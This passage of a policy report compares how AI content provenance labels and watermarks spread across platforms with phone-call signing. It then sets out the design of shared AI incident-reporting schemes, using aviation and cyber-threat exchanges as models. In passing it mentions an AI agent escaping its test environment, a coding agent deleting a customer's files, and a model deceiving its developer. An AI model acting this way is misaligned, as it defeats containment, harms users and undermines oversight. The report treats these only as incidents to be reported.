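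Marks often failed to pass from a model to the apps built on it. Many of the apps used models from Stability AI and Black Forest Labs. Both companies used an open-source watermark, but the researchers could not find it in many of those apps' images. If model makers built in a mark that appeared by default, app developers would have to remove it deliberately to produce unmarked images.

### What platforms do with marked files

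Platforms promised to use these marks well before auditors tested them. In May 2024, TikTok said it would automatically label AI-made photos, videos and audio using C2PA records, Fortune (2024) reported. *Governance of AI-Generated Content* (2026), a study of 40 platforms' policies, found that nine, including Facebook, Instagram, LinkedIn, TikTok and YouTube, said they looked for signatures or other marks in uploads.

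The Washington Post's *We uploaded a fake video to 8 social apps* (2025) describes a test from October 2025, in which the newspaper posted one video from OpenAI's Sora, with a valid C2PA record, on eight platforms. Only YouTube disclosed that the video was not real, in a description that viewers had to open. One video is a tiny sample, but all eight platforms stripped the record, and the newspaper used default settings, as most people would.

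That month Indicator, a publication that investigates digital deception, reported a much larger test in which it posted 516 AI-generated images and videos on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube. The platforms labelled 169 of them, or 33%. Pinterest labelled the largest share, 55%. TikTok labelled videos from its own AI tool but none from other companies' tools. Google and Meta often failed to label content from their own generators.

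Indicator repeated the exercise in March 2026 with more than 200 images and videos from Google, Meta and OpenAI. Every platform except Instagram had improved. The outcome depended on how a file was made, which platform it was uploaded to and which device was used to upload it.

In the newest test, from 21 September 2026, Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues made 17 photorealistic images and videos with ten popular AI tools and uploaded them to Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube. After 24 hours, they found automatic labels on 36 of the 59 uploads.

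| Test | Sample | Share labelled |
|---|---|---|
| The Washington Post, October 2025 | 1 video on 8 platforms | 1 of 8 |
| Indicator, October 2025 | 516 posts on 5 platforms | 33% overall |
| Indicator, March 2026 | Over 200 images and videos on 5 platforms | LinkedIn and Pinterest 67%, YouTube about 50%, TikTok about a third, Instagram 14% |
| Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues, September 2026 | 59 uploads on 4 platforms | Instagram 82%, YouTube 63%, TikTok 59%, X 41% |

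Most of the remaining failures in September were the platforms' fault. Fifteen of the 17 files carried a machine-readable signal. The other two accounted for only seven of the 59 uploads, so at least 16 of the 23 unlabelled posts had a signal that the platform missed or ignored.

The rows of the table do not show a clean trend, because the tests used different tools and platforms. In September, YouTube labelled five of only eight uploads, which is consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 25% to 90%. Instagram's improvement is easier to believe. In March it labelled 15 of 105 images from Google, Meta and OpenAI, and in September it labelled all five files from the same three companies. At the March rate, five out of five would happen by chance less than once in 10,000 tries.

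Platforms have made less progress in keeping records. When Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues downloaded files they had posted, most of the original signals were gone, except those that Google's and OpenAI's own checkers could read. The survival of those signals supports the case for watermarks as a second route. YouTube wrote its AI label into some files. TikTok did so consistently, including as a C2PA record, which shows that a large platform can attach a record to the copies it sends out.

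All these tests used files straight from the generator, with any marks intact. The researchers also collected 10,722 ordinary posts from the four platforms and examined 500 by eye. They found 43 deepfakes in posts collected with keywords such as "war", "flood" and "police", and only 14 of the 43 (33%) had a platform label. The median deepfake in the wider sample had 160,000 views. The researchers may have missed the most convincing fakes, and 43 is a small sample, but 33% is probably a better guide to how well labels protect people from deception than the 61% from the upload test.

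A label may also be hard to notice. In the full collection, the label was directly visible on all labelled posts from TikTok and X, 82% of those from YouTube and 60% of those from Instagram. Viewers had to click once or twice to see the label on the others.

Nobody has produced comparable figures for audio. The tests above covered images and video. Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues left audio to future work, but noted that YouTube was the only one of the four platforms to point out synthetic sound. Version 2.3 of the C2PA standard, published in early 2026, added support for another common audio format and for live video. An assessor should record audio coverage as unknown, because support in a standard or a generator does not show that any listener receives the provenance information.

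### Counting members instead of files

The most impressive figure for C2PA's adoption counts organisations, not the coverage of provenance records. In February 2026 C2PA announced that "more than 6,000 members and affiliates have live applications" of its standard. An earlier wording of the announcement said only that thousands of organisations implemented the standard and contributed to its development. *The State of Content Authenticity in 2026* (2026), published by the Content Authenticity Initiative, an Adobe-founded group that promotes the standard, gives the group's membership as more than 6,000. The similarity suggests that C2PA's figure may be a count of members, some of whom may have no working product.

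The Content Authenticity Initiative had 4,000 members in late 2024 and 5,000 eight months later, according to its *5,000 members* (2025). As membership grew toward 6,000, Indicator found labels on a third of its test posts. Membership can grow quickly when joining costs little, and the member count doesn't measure how many files each member signs.

A company's membership in C2PA does not always show whether it attaches provenance records or labels AI content. Meta sits on C2PA's steering committee, but Indicator found in March that it did not seem to attach C2PA records to images from its meta.ai service. The image that Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues made with Meta's tool in September had unsigned metadata but still no C2PA record. TikTok joined the steering committee in July 2026, but two months later it failed to label an image and a video from OpenAI with valid records. X left C2PA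 after Elon Musk bought the company, yet in September it labelled every test file from Google, OpenAI, Runway and its sister company xAI.

C2PA's list of conforming products is a stricter count than its membership. The Content Authenticity Initiative's *C2PA conformance program* explains that a company must sign a legal agreement and submit evidence about its product before the product is listed. An assessor can therefore use the list to find out which members have built something. However, a listed product may have few users or come with its provenance feature switched off.

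Platforms could publish better figures but seldom do. Meta's *Labeling AI Content* reports that over 29 days in October 2024, users saw AI labels on more than 360 million pieces of content on Facebook alone. Nobody can turn that into a coverage rate without knowing how much unlabelled AI content Facebook carried. The EU's public database of moderation decisions does not help, because it cannot be filtered for labelling decisions. Andy Parsons of Adobe, who helped to build C2PA, told Indicator in 2025 that platforms sometimes read the records for internal purposes and show users nothing.

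### Five years of counting signed phone calls

American telephone carriers have a similar chain and much better figures. Fraudsters often fake the number shown on the recipient's phone. Under STIR/SHAKEN, the carrier where a call begins signs the caller's number, and the carrier at the other end checks the signature. In the strongest form, full attestation, the first carrier confirms that it knows the customer and that the customer may use the number.

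TransNexus, which sells software for signing calls, has published monthly figures since April 2021, using data from hundreds of phone companies. Its *STIR/SHAKEN statistics from August 2026* (2026) reports that 54.8% of calls still had a signature on arrival, the highest share so far. The share with full attestation was 33.8%, up from 25.2% in October 2025 and 30.1% in December 2025.

The receiving companies count these calls, so signatures lost in transit do not inflate the result. The total includes unsigned calls, so the figure is the share of all counted calls that arrive signed. TransNexus sees only its customers' traffic, but because it measures the same thing every month, an assessor can tell whether coverage is rising.

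Most of the loss occurs outside the largest carriers. Another telecoms company, TNS (2025), found that 84% of calls between seven leading carriers were signed and verified in the first half of 2025, compared with 21% of calls from smaller carriers. The figure for the leading carriers was already 85% in 2023, according to TNS (2024), but only 17% of their calls to smaller carriers arrived with a signature. Pressing the leading carriers to sign more calls would have added little, just as perfect signing adds only two points in the invented example for images.

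Some call signatures are lost because older equipment in the phone network does not use Internet technology and cannot carry them, much as a C2PA record may not survive an upload. TransNexus suspects that some companies route calls through such equipment on purpose, to hide that they signed them. Similarly, someone can take a screenshot of an image to get rid of its record.

The phone figures also help show whether signatures deserve trust. In August 2026, software identified 3.2% of all calls as robocalls, compared with 1.6% of calls with full attestation. But the ten companies with the highest share of robocalls among their signed calls gave full attestation to 71% of the calls they signed. In April 2026, the FCC's *Enhancing STIR-SHAKEN to Combat Illegal Robocalls* (2026) proposed stricter standards for attestation. High coverage with false signatures could be worse than low coverage,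 because recipients would trust the wrong calls.

Little more than half of phone calls arrive signed, even though federal rules are in force and the monthly figures go back more than five years. Pictures pass through a wider variety of companies than calls do, and many of the people who post them have no interest in keeping their provenance records. A forecast that the marking laws of 2026 will bring nearly complete coverage within a year or two therefore needs strong evidence.

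Each large platform could publish a similar series for images: the share of all uploads that arrive with a valid record, the share that still have one when users download them, and the share of posts with a visible label. Until platforms do, outsiders can upload the same mix of test files every few months. About 100 uploads per platform would give a margin of error of roughly ten percentage points, and 400 would reduce it to five.

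### How to recognise a stall

Slow progress and a stall look alike in a single audit, and announcements can continue long after real adoption has stopped. The table lists warning signs and a figure for detecting each one.

| Sign | Figure to follow | Recent evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Signatures without launches | Share of signatories' products whose output has a valid record | No C2PA record on the Meta image tested in September 2026 |
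| Marks nobody can read | Share of providers with a public detector, and share of edited files it recognises | No dedicated detector at 7 of 13 providers |
| Records that platforms discard | Share of test files that keep their record after upload and download | Most signals lost in September 2026 |
| Labels moved out of sight | Share of labels visible without a click | 60% on Instagram, 82% on YouTube |
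| Features quietly dropped | Number of products that passed the last test but fail the same test now | No regular count |

The figures on detectors come from an August 2026 test by Indicator and the human rights organisation WITNESS. They looked for public detectors from 13 large providers of AI images, video and audio, soon after laws in California and the EU began to require them. Only one of the six providers with a dedicated detector had a tool that recognised every image from its own generator.

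A detector that works on original files may fail on the versions people post. The Next Web's *Meta’s AI detector can’t catch its own cropped fakes* describes a Reuters test of 40 images from Meta's generator. Meta's detector recognised all 40 originals but missed 55% after Reuters cropped them to between a third and a half of their size. Meta replied that the detector was still a preview. An assessor should ask for detection rates on cropped, resized and compressed files, since users routinely make such changes.

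Dropped features are the hardest sign to spot because companies rarely announce them. Repeating old tests with the same products and settings can reveal them. In March 2026, YouTube correctly labelled all the OpenAI content in Indicator's test, according to IPTC (2026), a standards body for news media. In September, it did not label the OpenAI video that Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues uploaded, though they may have made it with a different OpenAI tool. One video cannot establish that YouTube dropped anything, but repeated failures of this kind would.

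Retests can also reveal unannounced progress. The Washington Post reported in October 2025 that the version of Sora for software developers attached no C2PA record. But the Sora video that researchers made in OpenAI's developer playground for the September 2026 audit had one.

Small changes between tests may be due to chance. With 100 uploads to a platform in each of two rounds, a rise or fall of less than about 14 percentage points is weak evidence of a real change. Several rounds without a clear rise, while coverage is still well below full, would be better evidence that it has stalled.

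By that standard, labelling has not stalled, since Instagram and most of the platforms Indicator tested have improved. Progress on preserving provenance records is less certain. All eight platforms stripped them in October 2025, and the four in the September 2026 test still discarded most of the original records. Advocates for provenance records would therefore do better to press platforms to preserve them than to recruit more C2PA members.

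## The steps applied to shared incident reporting

A pool of incident reports can become useful long before every developer contributes to it. Suppose that the same fault, such as a gap in a common method of confining AI agents, strikes once at each of eight developers. One report looks like a single company's mistake, but three would lead an analyst to look for a common cause. Let p be the chance that a developer reports its incident, and suppose that the eight decide independently. The analyst misses the pattern if no report arrives, or only one or two, so the chance of seeing it is

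1 − (1 − p)^8 − 8p(1 − p)^7 − 28p²(1 − p)^6.

If p is 50%, the chances of receiving no report, one report and two reports are 1, 8 and 28 in 256. These add up to 14%, so the analyst sees the pattern 86% of the time. The table compares this with a fault that one report can reveal and one that takes reports from all eight developers.

| Chance that each developer reports | One report needed | Three reports needed | Eight reports needed |
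|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 57% | 4% | Under 0.1% |
| 20% | 83% | 20% | Under 0.1% |
| 50% | 99.6% | 86% | 0.4% |
| 80% | Over 99.9% | 99.9% | 17% |

The value curve for three reports is S-shaped and steepest where p is about 29%. Raising p from 20% to 30% adds about 25 percentage points to the chance of seeing the pattern, but raising it from 80% to 90% adds only about 0.1 points. Partial adoption is therefore worth much more here than to someone judging unmarked items. In the earlier example, where half of all photographs were AI-made, an editor would not print an unmarked picture until 95% of the AI-made ones carried readable marks.

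More detailed reports also change the curve. A single report that explains exactly why a safeguard failed may be enough to reveal the fault, which moves the scheme from the middle column of the table to the column on its left. A scheme with few members should therefore ask for detailed reports, even if it receives fewer of them.

Advocates recruit firms, so it helps to convert these percentages into a number of members. If members report every incident, three are enough for the analyst to see the pattern, but two are not. Real members will miss some incidents. If each reports 80% of the time, the chance of seeing the pattern is 51% with three members, 82% with four and 94% with five. Five reliable members would be a reasonable target for a fault that affects every developer. Faults that affect fewer developers need more reporting. If a fault affects only four of the eight developers and each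 reports half the time, the chance is 31%.

### When developers withhold their worst incidents

The calculation assumes that developers are as willing to report a serious incident as a minor one. Suppose that nine incidents in ten are minor, and that developers report half of the minor ones but only a tenth of the serious ones. They then report 46% of all incidents. An assessor who put that figure into the formula would expect the pool to reveal a common fault 80% of the time. For a fault that causes serious incidents, the true probability is 4%.

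Developers may also stop reporting at the same time. Suppose they all report except when a lawsuit is in the news, which is half the time. The analyst then sees the pattern 50% of the time. If each developer decided independently, with the same average rate of reporting, the analyst would see it 86% of the time. An assessor should therefore estimate reporting separately for serious incidents and ask what might make several firms stop at once.

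### What a report costs the developer that files it

A developer that reports a failure may lose customers, give evidence to people who sue it, and save its rivals the work of finding the same fault.

Economists studied this problem when the US government began encouraging firms to share information about computer break-ins. *Sharing Information on Computer Systems Security* (Gordon, Loeb and Lucyshyn, 2003) models two firms that each decide how much to spend on security and how much of the resulting knowledge to share. In the simplest version, knowledge from one firm replaces some of the other's spending.

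Suppose two firms would each spend $10 million on security if they acted alone, and each shares half of what its spending produces. Each then needs to spend only $6.67 million, because half of its partner's spending provides the other $3.33 million worth of protection. Both firms are as secure as before at two-thirds of the cost.

Suppose one firm stops sharing. Its partner has to spend $10 million again. Half of that spending still benefits the first firm, which can cut its spending to $5 million. It saves $1.67 million by withholding information that cost nothing to share. Its partner can reason the same way, and if both stop, each spends $10 million again. Gordon and colleagues concluded that without extra incentives the stable outcome is no sharing at all. They cite a 2002 survey in which about 48% of respondents said their companies notified nobody after a security incident, and fewer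 than 10% notified an industry sharing centre.

Their model also shows that sharing can make firms less secure. Sharing always lowers a member's total expected cost, but a member may cut its own security spending so far that break-ins become more likely. In one example, the chance of a break-in rises from 0.185% to 0.194%. Members accept this because they save more than they expect to lose, but the model omits harm to people outside the two firms, so the public might not accept the added risk. AI developers in a reporting pool could similarly test their own systems less because they expect others to warn them.

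Gal-Or and Ghose (2005), in *The Economic Incentives for Sharing Security Information*, reached a more hopeful result by adding customers to the model. They assumed that customers trust a firm more when they know it works with a competitor to prevent break-ins. Sharing then increases sales, although a firm loses customers if its reports leak. When the gain in trust is large enough, sharing by one firm leads the other to share more. A firm that publicly commits before its rival also shares more than it would if both decided at once.

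Large firms share more in this model, because a gain in trust is worth more to a firm with more sales. Firms with similar products, which are otherwise under pressure to cut prices, also share more. But neither firm shares anything if cooperation makes customers less confident. Free-riding can also return if shared knowledge lowers the rival's cost of serving each extra customer, because the rival can then undercut the firm that helped it.

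The two models therefore differ mainly in how sharing affects a firm's sales. Neither was designed for AI, and each has only two firms. An AI developer that reports near misses might win over cautious business customers, or a competitor might cite its failures in sales material. Leaks make the second outcome more likely. Gal-Or and Ghose describe how, in 2003, the software security firm NGSS broke off relations with CERT, a government-sponsored reporting centre, after claiming that CERT had passed its reports to potential competitors.

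Gal-Or and Ghose also assume that a leak does a firm less damage when its rival shares more, because customers who want to leave are more likely to hear about the rival's failures too. If that holds for AI, reporting harms the first developer most and does less harm as others join. With text watermarks, holding out becomes more attractive as others join, because the last hold-out gains the most customers. The share of hold-outs that are waiting for others to join may therefore be larger for incident reporting than for watermarks. The exception is a developer that looks safest because it alone has published no incidents, but a reporting scheme can remove most of that advantage by publishing incidents without developers' names.

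Who may read the reports also affects who files them. Suppose a repeat of the fault would cost each of the eight developers $10 million, three reports would prevent it, and filing one costs $2 million in legal work and lost business. If everyone can read the reports, the three developers that file gain $8 million each and the other five gain $10 million, so every developer would rather be one of the five. If only contributors can read them, a developer that doesn't file gains nothing, and filing pays once two others have filed. Restricting access therefore turns free-riding into a coordination problem, as a moderate fine did in the two-firm watermark game.

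A closed pool leaves users of companies that don't contribute exposed to faults that others know how to fix. A compromise would give contributors the lessons immediately and everyone else a month later, with no delay when lives are at risk.

### Fifty years of aviation reports

On 1 December 1974, TWA Flight 514 hit a mountain on its approach to Dulles Airport in Virginia, killing everyone on board. The crew had misunderstood a clearance from air traffic control and descended too early. NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System, in *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026), reports that a crew from another airline had made the same mistake six weeks earlier and narrowly missed the mountain. That airline warned its own pilots but had no system for warning pilots at other airlines.

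The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, responded by paying for a national reporting scheme that NASA would run. According to *NASA seeks input on aviation safety program*, an article from the pilots' association AOPA, the FAA recognised that its enforcement role would discourage trust in the scheme. NASA began taking reports in April 1976.

The scheme offers its reporters limited immunity. A pilot who breaks a rule and reports it can avoid a fine or the suspension of a licence, even if the FAA finds that a violation took place. The scheme's *ASRS Program Briefing* sets out the conditions:

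- The violation was inadvertent.
- It did not involve a crime or an accident, or reveal that the person was unqualified or incompetent.
- The FAA has not found the person in violation during the previous five years.
- The person sent the report within 10 days of the violation, or of when they became aware of it or should have.

The FAA (2021) also promises not to use the reports in enforcement, except for crimes and accidents, and states that NASA has never breached a reporter's confidentiality. But if someone reports an accident or a crime, NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System forwards the report to the relevant agency with the reporter's name attached.

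Two analysts read each report within five working days and may telephone the person who filed it with questions. They combine reports of the same event, remove identifying details, return a slip to the sender as proof of filing, and destroy the original report. Selected accounts go into a public database. If a report describes a continuing danger, the analysts alert whoever can correct it, though they have no power to order a change. After an alert about confusing markings at Los Angeles airport, the airport said it would enlarge a painted "X" and move it closer to the runway's edge.

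NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System received about 400 reports a month in its early days and 8,841 a month in 2023. It now generally receives more than 10,000 a month, and has received over 2.3 million in total. It has issued more than 8,150 alerts, about one for every 280 reports. Most reports do not lead to an alert of their own, but analysts use them to see trends, and they supply material for research and a monthly newsletter.

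These volumes show that people trust the scheme, but they don't show what share of incidents gets reported, because nobody knows how many go unreported. Reports fell from 107,879 in 2019 to 65,656 in 2020, but the pandemic grounded much of the world's fleet in 2020, so the fall is weak evidence about pilots' willingness to report. NASA also acknowledges that nobody can know how many accidents the scheme has prevented.

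AI developers could copy much of this design, but three differences would make it harder to get the same results. One is that most aviation reports come from individuals, and the immunity protects the person who made the mistake. An AI scheme that accepted reports only from companies would have to satisfy their lawyers. Protecting engineers who report as well could bring in incidents that their companies would prefer to keep quiet.

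Pilots also value immunity because the FAA can suspend their licences. A developer that faces no penalty for a near miss gains nothing from a promise to waive one. Legal duties could therefore help a voluntary scheme by creating penalties that it can offer to waive.

Anonymity is the hardest part to copy. A pilot who files a report is one of many thousands, but a reader who learns that an unnamed developer's coding agent deleted a customer's files may have only a few companies to suspect. An AI scheme might have to delay publishing some accounts, combine several incidents into one lesson, or describe the fault without describing the product.

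### A cyber-threat exchange that lost most of its members

The American government's Automated Indicator Sharing scheme, which began in 2016, was less successful. It is a free, voluntary exchange in which companies and public bodies send each other machine-readable technical details of cyber threats. The 2015 law behind it protects private firms from liability if they share information by the approved procedures, according to the Intelligence Community OIG's *Interagency Joint Report on Compliance with the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act* (2025).

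The inspector general of the Department of Homeland Security published figures for the scheme in DHS OIG's *CISA Has Not Finalized Plans for Automated Cyber Threat Information Sharing* (2025):

| Year | Participants | Items shared (millions) |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 188 | 1.7 |
| 2018 | 252 | 4.4 |
| 2019 | 268 | 4.6 |
| 2020 | 304 | 12.0 |
| 2021 | 150 | 9.9 |
| 2022 | 135 | 0.8 |
| 2023 | 88 | 1.1 |
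| 2024 | 105 | 10.3 |

After the first four rows, participation halved in a year. An assessor who looked only at those rows would have concluded that the scheme had taken off. DHS OIG (2022), an earlier audit, found that membership had grown in 2019 and 2020 but that the agency in charge had made limited progress in improving the quality of the information. Poor quality may have driven members away, though the audits do not establish why they left. The 2025 audit criticised the agency for doing too little to recruit members. Only 10 of the 135 participants the auditors approached gave their views, and those who stay in a scheme and answer surveys about it are likely to be its more satisfied users.

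The number of items shared is an even less reliable sign of the scheme's health. It collapsed in 2022 because one federal body, which had shared about nine million items, stopped taking part. It recovered in 2024 mainly because a cybersecurity platform joined that March and supplied 89% of the items in the collection open to all participants. The platform passes on data from its own customers, much as a large Internet provider can adopt a security measure for the small networks it serves. Recruiting such a firm is efficient, but a scheme that depends on one contributor can suddenly lose most of its value if that contributor leaves.

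The decline happened even though the liability shield was in force throughout those years. The shield has since become less dependable. The law was due to expire in September 2025, and *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that a stopgap keeps the protections in place only until 11 December 2026. Banks, utilities and other industries want them extended to 2035. *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (Roll Call, 2026) reports that Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the committee responsible, insists that any long-term renewal include a provision on speech. Information shared before the law expires stays protected, but firms cannot be sure that next year's reports will be.

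The aviation and cyber schemes differ in too many ways for a comparison to show which feature mattered most. Both offered legal protection, but the aviation scheme, which has lasted, also gives each reporter a personal benefit and employs experts who turn raw reports into usable lessons. An AI scheme that offered only a database and legal protection would be more like the cyber scheme, which shrank.

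### What AI developers report now

Public databases already collect reports of AI failures without help from developers. The best known are the AI Incident Database, run by a nonprofit, and the OECD's AI Incidents Monitor, and both rely heavily on news reports. Stanford University's AI Index counted 233 incidents in the AI Incident Database for 2024. These databases include deepfake scams, harmful chatbot conversations and driverless car crashes, because victims or witnesses can talk to journalists. They leave out most near misses inside companies, such as an agent that gets out of its test environment before an engineer stops it. News stories also seldom explain the technical cause, which other developers most need to know.

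Developers exchange some information privately through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group. In 2025 its members agreed to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous capabilities, and three of them now also use the forum to share evidence of model copying. This information could reach other members faster than it would through any public database, but developers outside the forum may learn nothing from it. There appears to be no published count of these exchanges, so outsiders cannot tell how often they happen.

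The law now requires some incident reports, though mainly to governments. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, and to alert an authority within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. The term covers harm from a catastrophic risk, and deaths or injuries that result from the theft of a model's weights or a loss of control over a model. It also covers a model that deceives its developer, outside a test, in a way that clearly increases catastrophic risk. Most near misses would not meet this definition.

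From 1 January 2027, New York's RAISE Act will require developers to report incidents within 72 hours. In the EU, developers of the most capable general-purpose models must report serious incidents to the AI Office without undue delay. The code of practice for those models sets deadlines of two to 15 days, depending on the harm.

A report to a regulator helps the regulator investigate and may deter carelessness, but other developers learn nothing from it unless the regulator passes the lesson on. California will publish anonymised summaries once a year, beginning in 2027, so no official count is available yet. An annual summary may help lawmakers judge whether the law works, but it could arrive many months too late for a developer with the same fault. NASA's analysts, by contrast, read a pilot's report within a week.

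Splitting reports among separate recipients can also hide a pattern. Suppose each of the eight developers again has a 50% chance of reporting, and those that report choose at random among three bodies that do not share reports. The chance that at least one body receives three or more reports is about 38%, compared with 86% for a single pool. This problem is smaller for the most serious incidents, because developers that operate in many jurisdictions may have to report the same incident to several regulators. For near misses, the calculation supports the idea behind the tool by Zhu and colleagues, which sends one report to everyone concerned.

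The most recent international promise is the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security of 9 November 2026, which is still open to new signatories. A report by the Turkish news agency Anadolu Ajansı, *Bazı ülkeler ve teknoloji şirketleri yapay zeka güvenliğine ilişkin bildiri imzaladı* (2026), lists signatories including the leaders of Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway, and the heads of ten companies, among them Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI.

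*AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the signatories promised to share alerts about serious incidents but set no deadlines. The French safety group CeSIA told Stanciuc's outlet that the call lacks enforcement power. Google, Meta, the United States and China did not sign. On the figures above, the four companies named could be enough to reveal a fault that affects them all, if each reliably told the others. The call does not yet provide a way to check whether they do.

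### Who should start, and what would bring in the rest

The best first movers are probably four or five large developers that already belong to the Frontier Model Forum or have signed the Paris Call. They run the most widely used systems, so they encounter more failures than small firms do, and the model by Gal-Or and Ghose suggests that large firms have more to gain from sharing. They should announce a shared start date, because a developer that started reporting before the others would face the greatest risk to its reputation.

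The scheme should next recruit cloud companies that host other firms' models. Like the platform that revived the cyber exchange, a host can report on behalf of many customers who would never do so themselves. The scheme should recruit at least two hosts so that it can continue if it loses one.

Different kinds of incident need different levers. A legal duty to report suits serious harm, which developers have the most reason to hide and the public has the strongest claim to know about. Near misses are too numerous and too hard to define for a duty to work well, and a developer that fears punishment can avoid recording them. A voluntary scheme with side benefits and limited immunity is more promising for these. According to the earlier table of levers, if the curve is S-shaped and developers are waiting for one another, a contract that takes effect once enough of them have signed would also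 be suitable.

The limits on immunity could follow the aviation rules. A regulator could waive fines for a developer that reports an inadvertent failure within 10 days, if nobody was hurt and the developer has not recently broken the same rule. It should not waive them for deliberate violations or for harm that has already occurred. Protection for reports should not expire, and it should extend to employees who report without their company's permission.

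A body that neither regulates nor competes with the developers should receive the reports, as the Linux Foundation's draft SAFE scheme proposes. Regulators should also have a duty to pass it the technical lessons from the serious incidents they learn about, without naming the developer. Otherwise the voluntary pool would contain only the milder failures. Gal-Or and Ghose add the condition that members of any such alliance must not use it to coordinate prices.

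### Measuring how much reaches the pool

The share of incidents that reach the pool, at each level of severity, is a better measure of coverage than the number of members or reports. The cyber exchange showed that neither number is a good measure. The total number of incidents is unknown, but an assessor can estimate the share from incidents that come to light in other ways.

Suppose journalists, courts and outside researchers uncover 40 serious incidents in a year, and 10 of them were already in the pool. The pool seems to capture about 25% of serious incidents. With a sample of only 40, the true share could plausibly be from about 15% to 40%. It could be even lower if developers tend to report the incidents they expect to become public anyway. Public databases are useful for this check because they do not depend on developers.

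Near misses rarely come to light unless developers report them, so measuring how many go unreported requires access to the developers. An auditor could take a random sample of 100 entries from each member's internal incident log and count how many the member had sent to the pool. Outside researchers could run a cheaper test. When they find a flaw that affects several models, they could tell only some of the developers, then check whether the others receive a warning through the pool before the researchers contact them directly. This test would be safe only if the flaw is minor and the delay is short.

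Each quarter, the operator should publish the results, the share of reports that come from the largest contributor, and the usual delay before other developers receive a warning. If members report 80% of minor incidents but only 10% of serious ones, recruiting more members of the same kind will add little, and the scheme should strengthen its confidentiality or seek a legal duty to report instead. If reporting is high but warnings take six months, the scheme needs more analysts.
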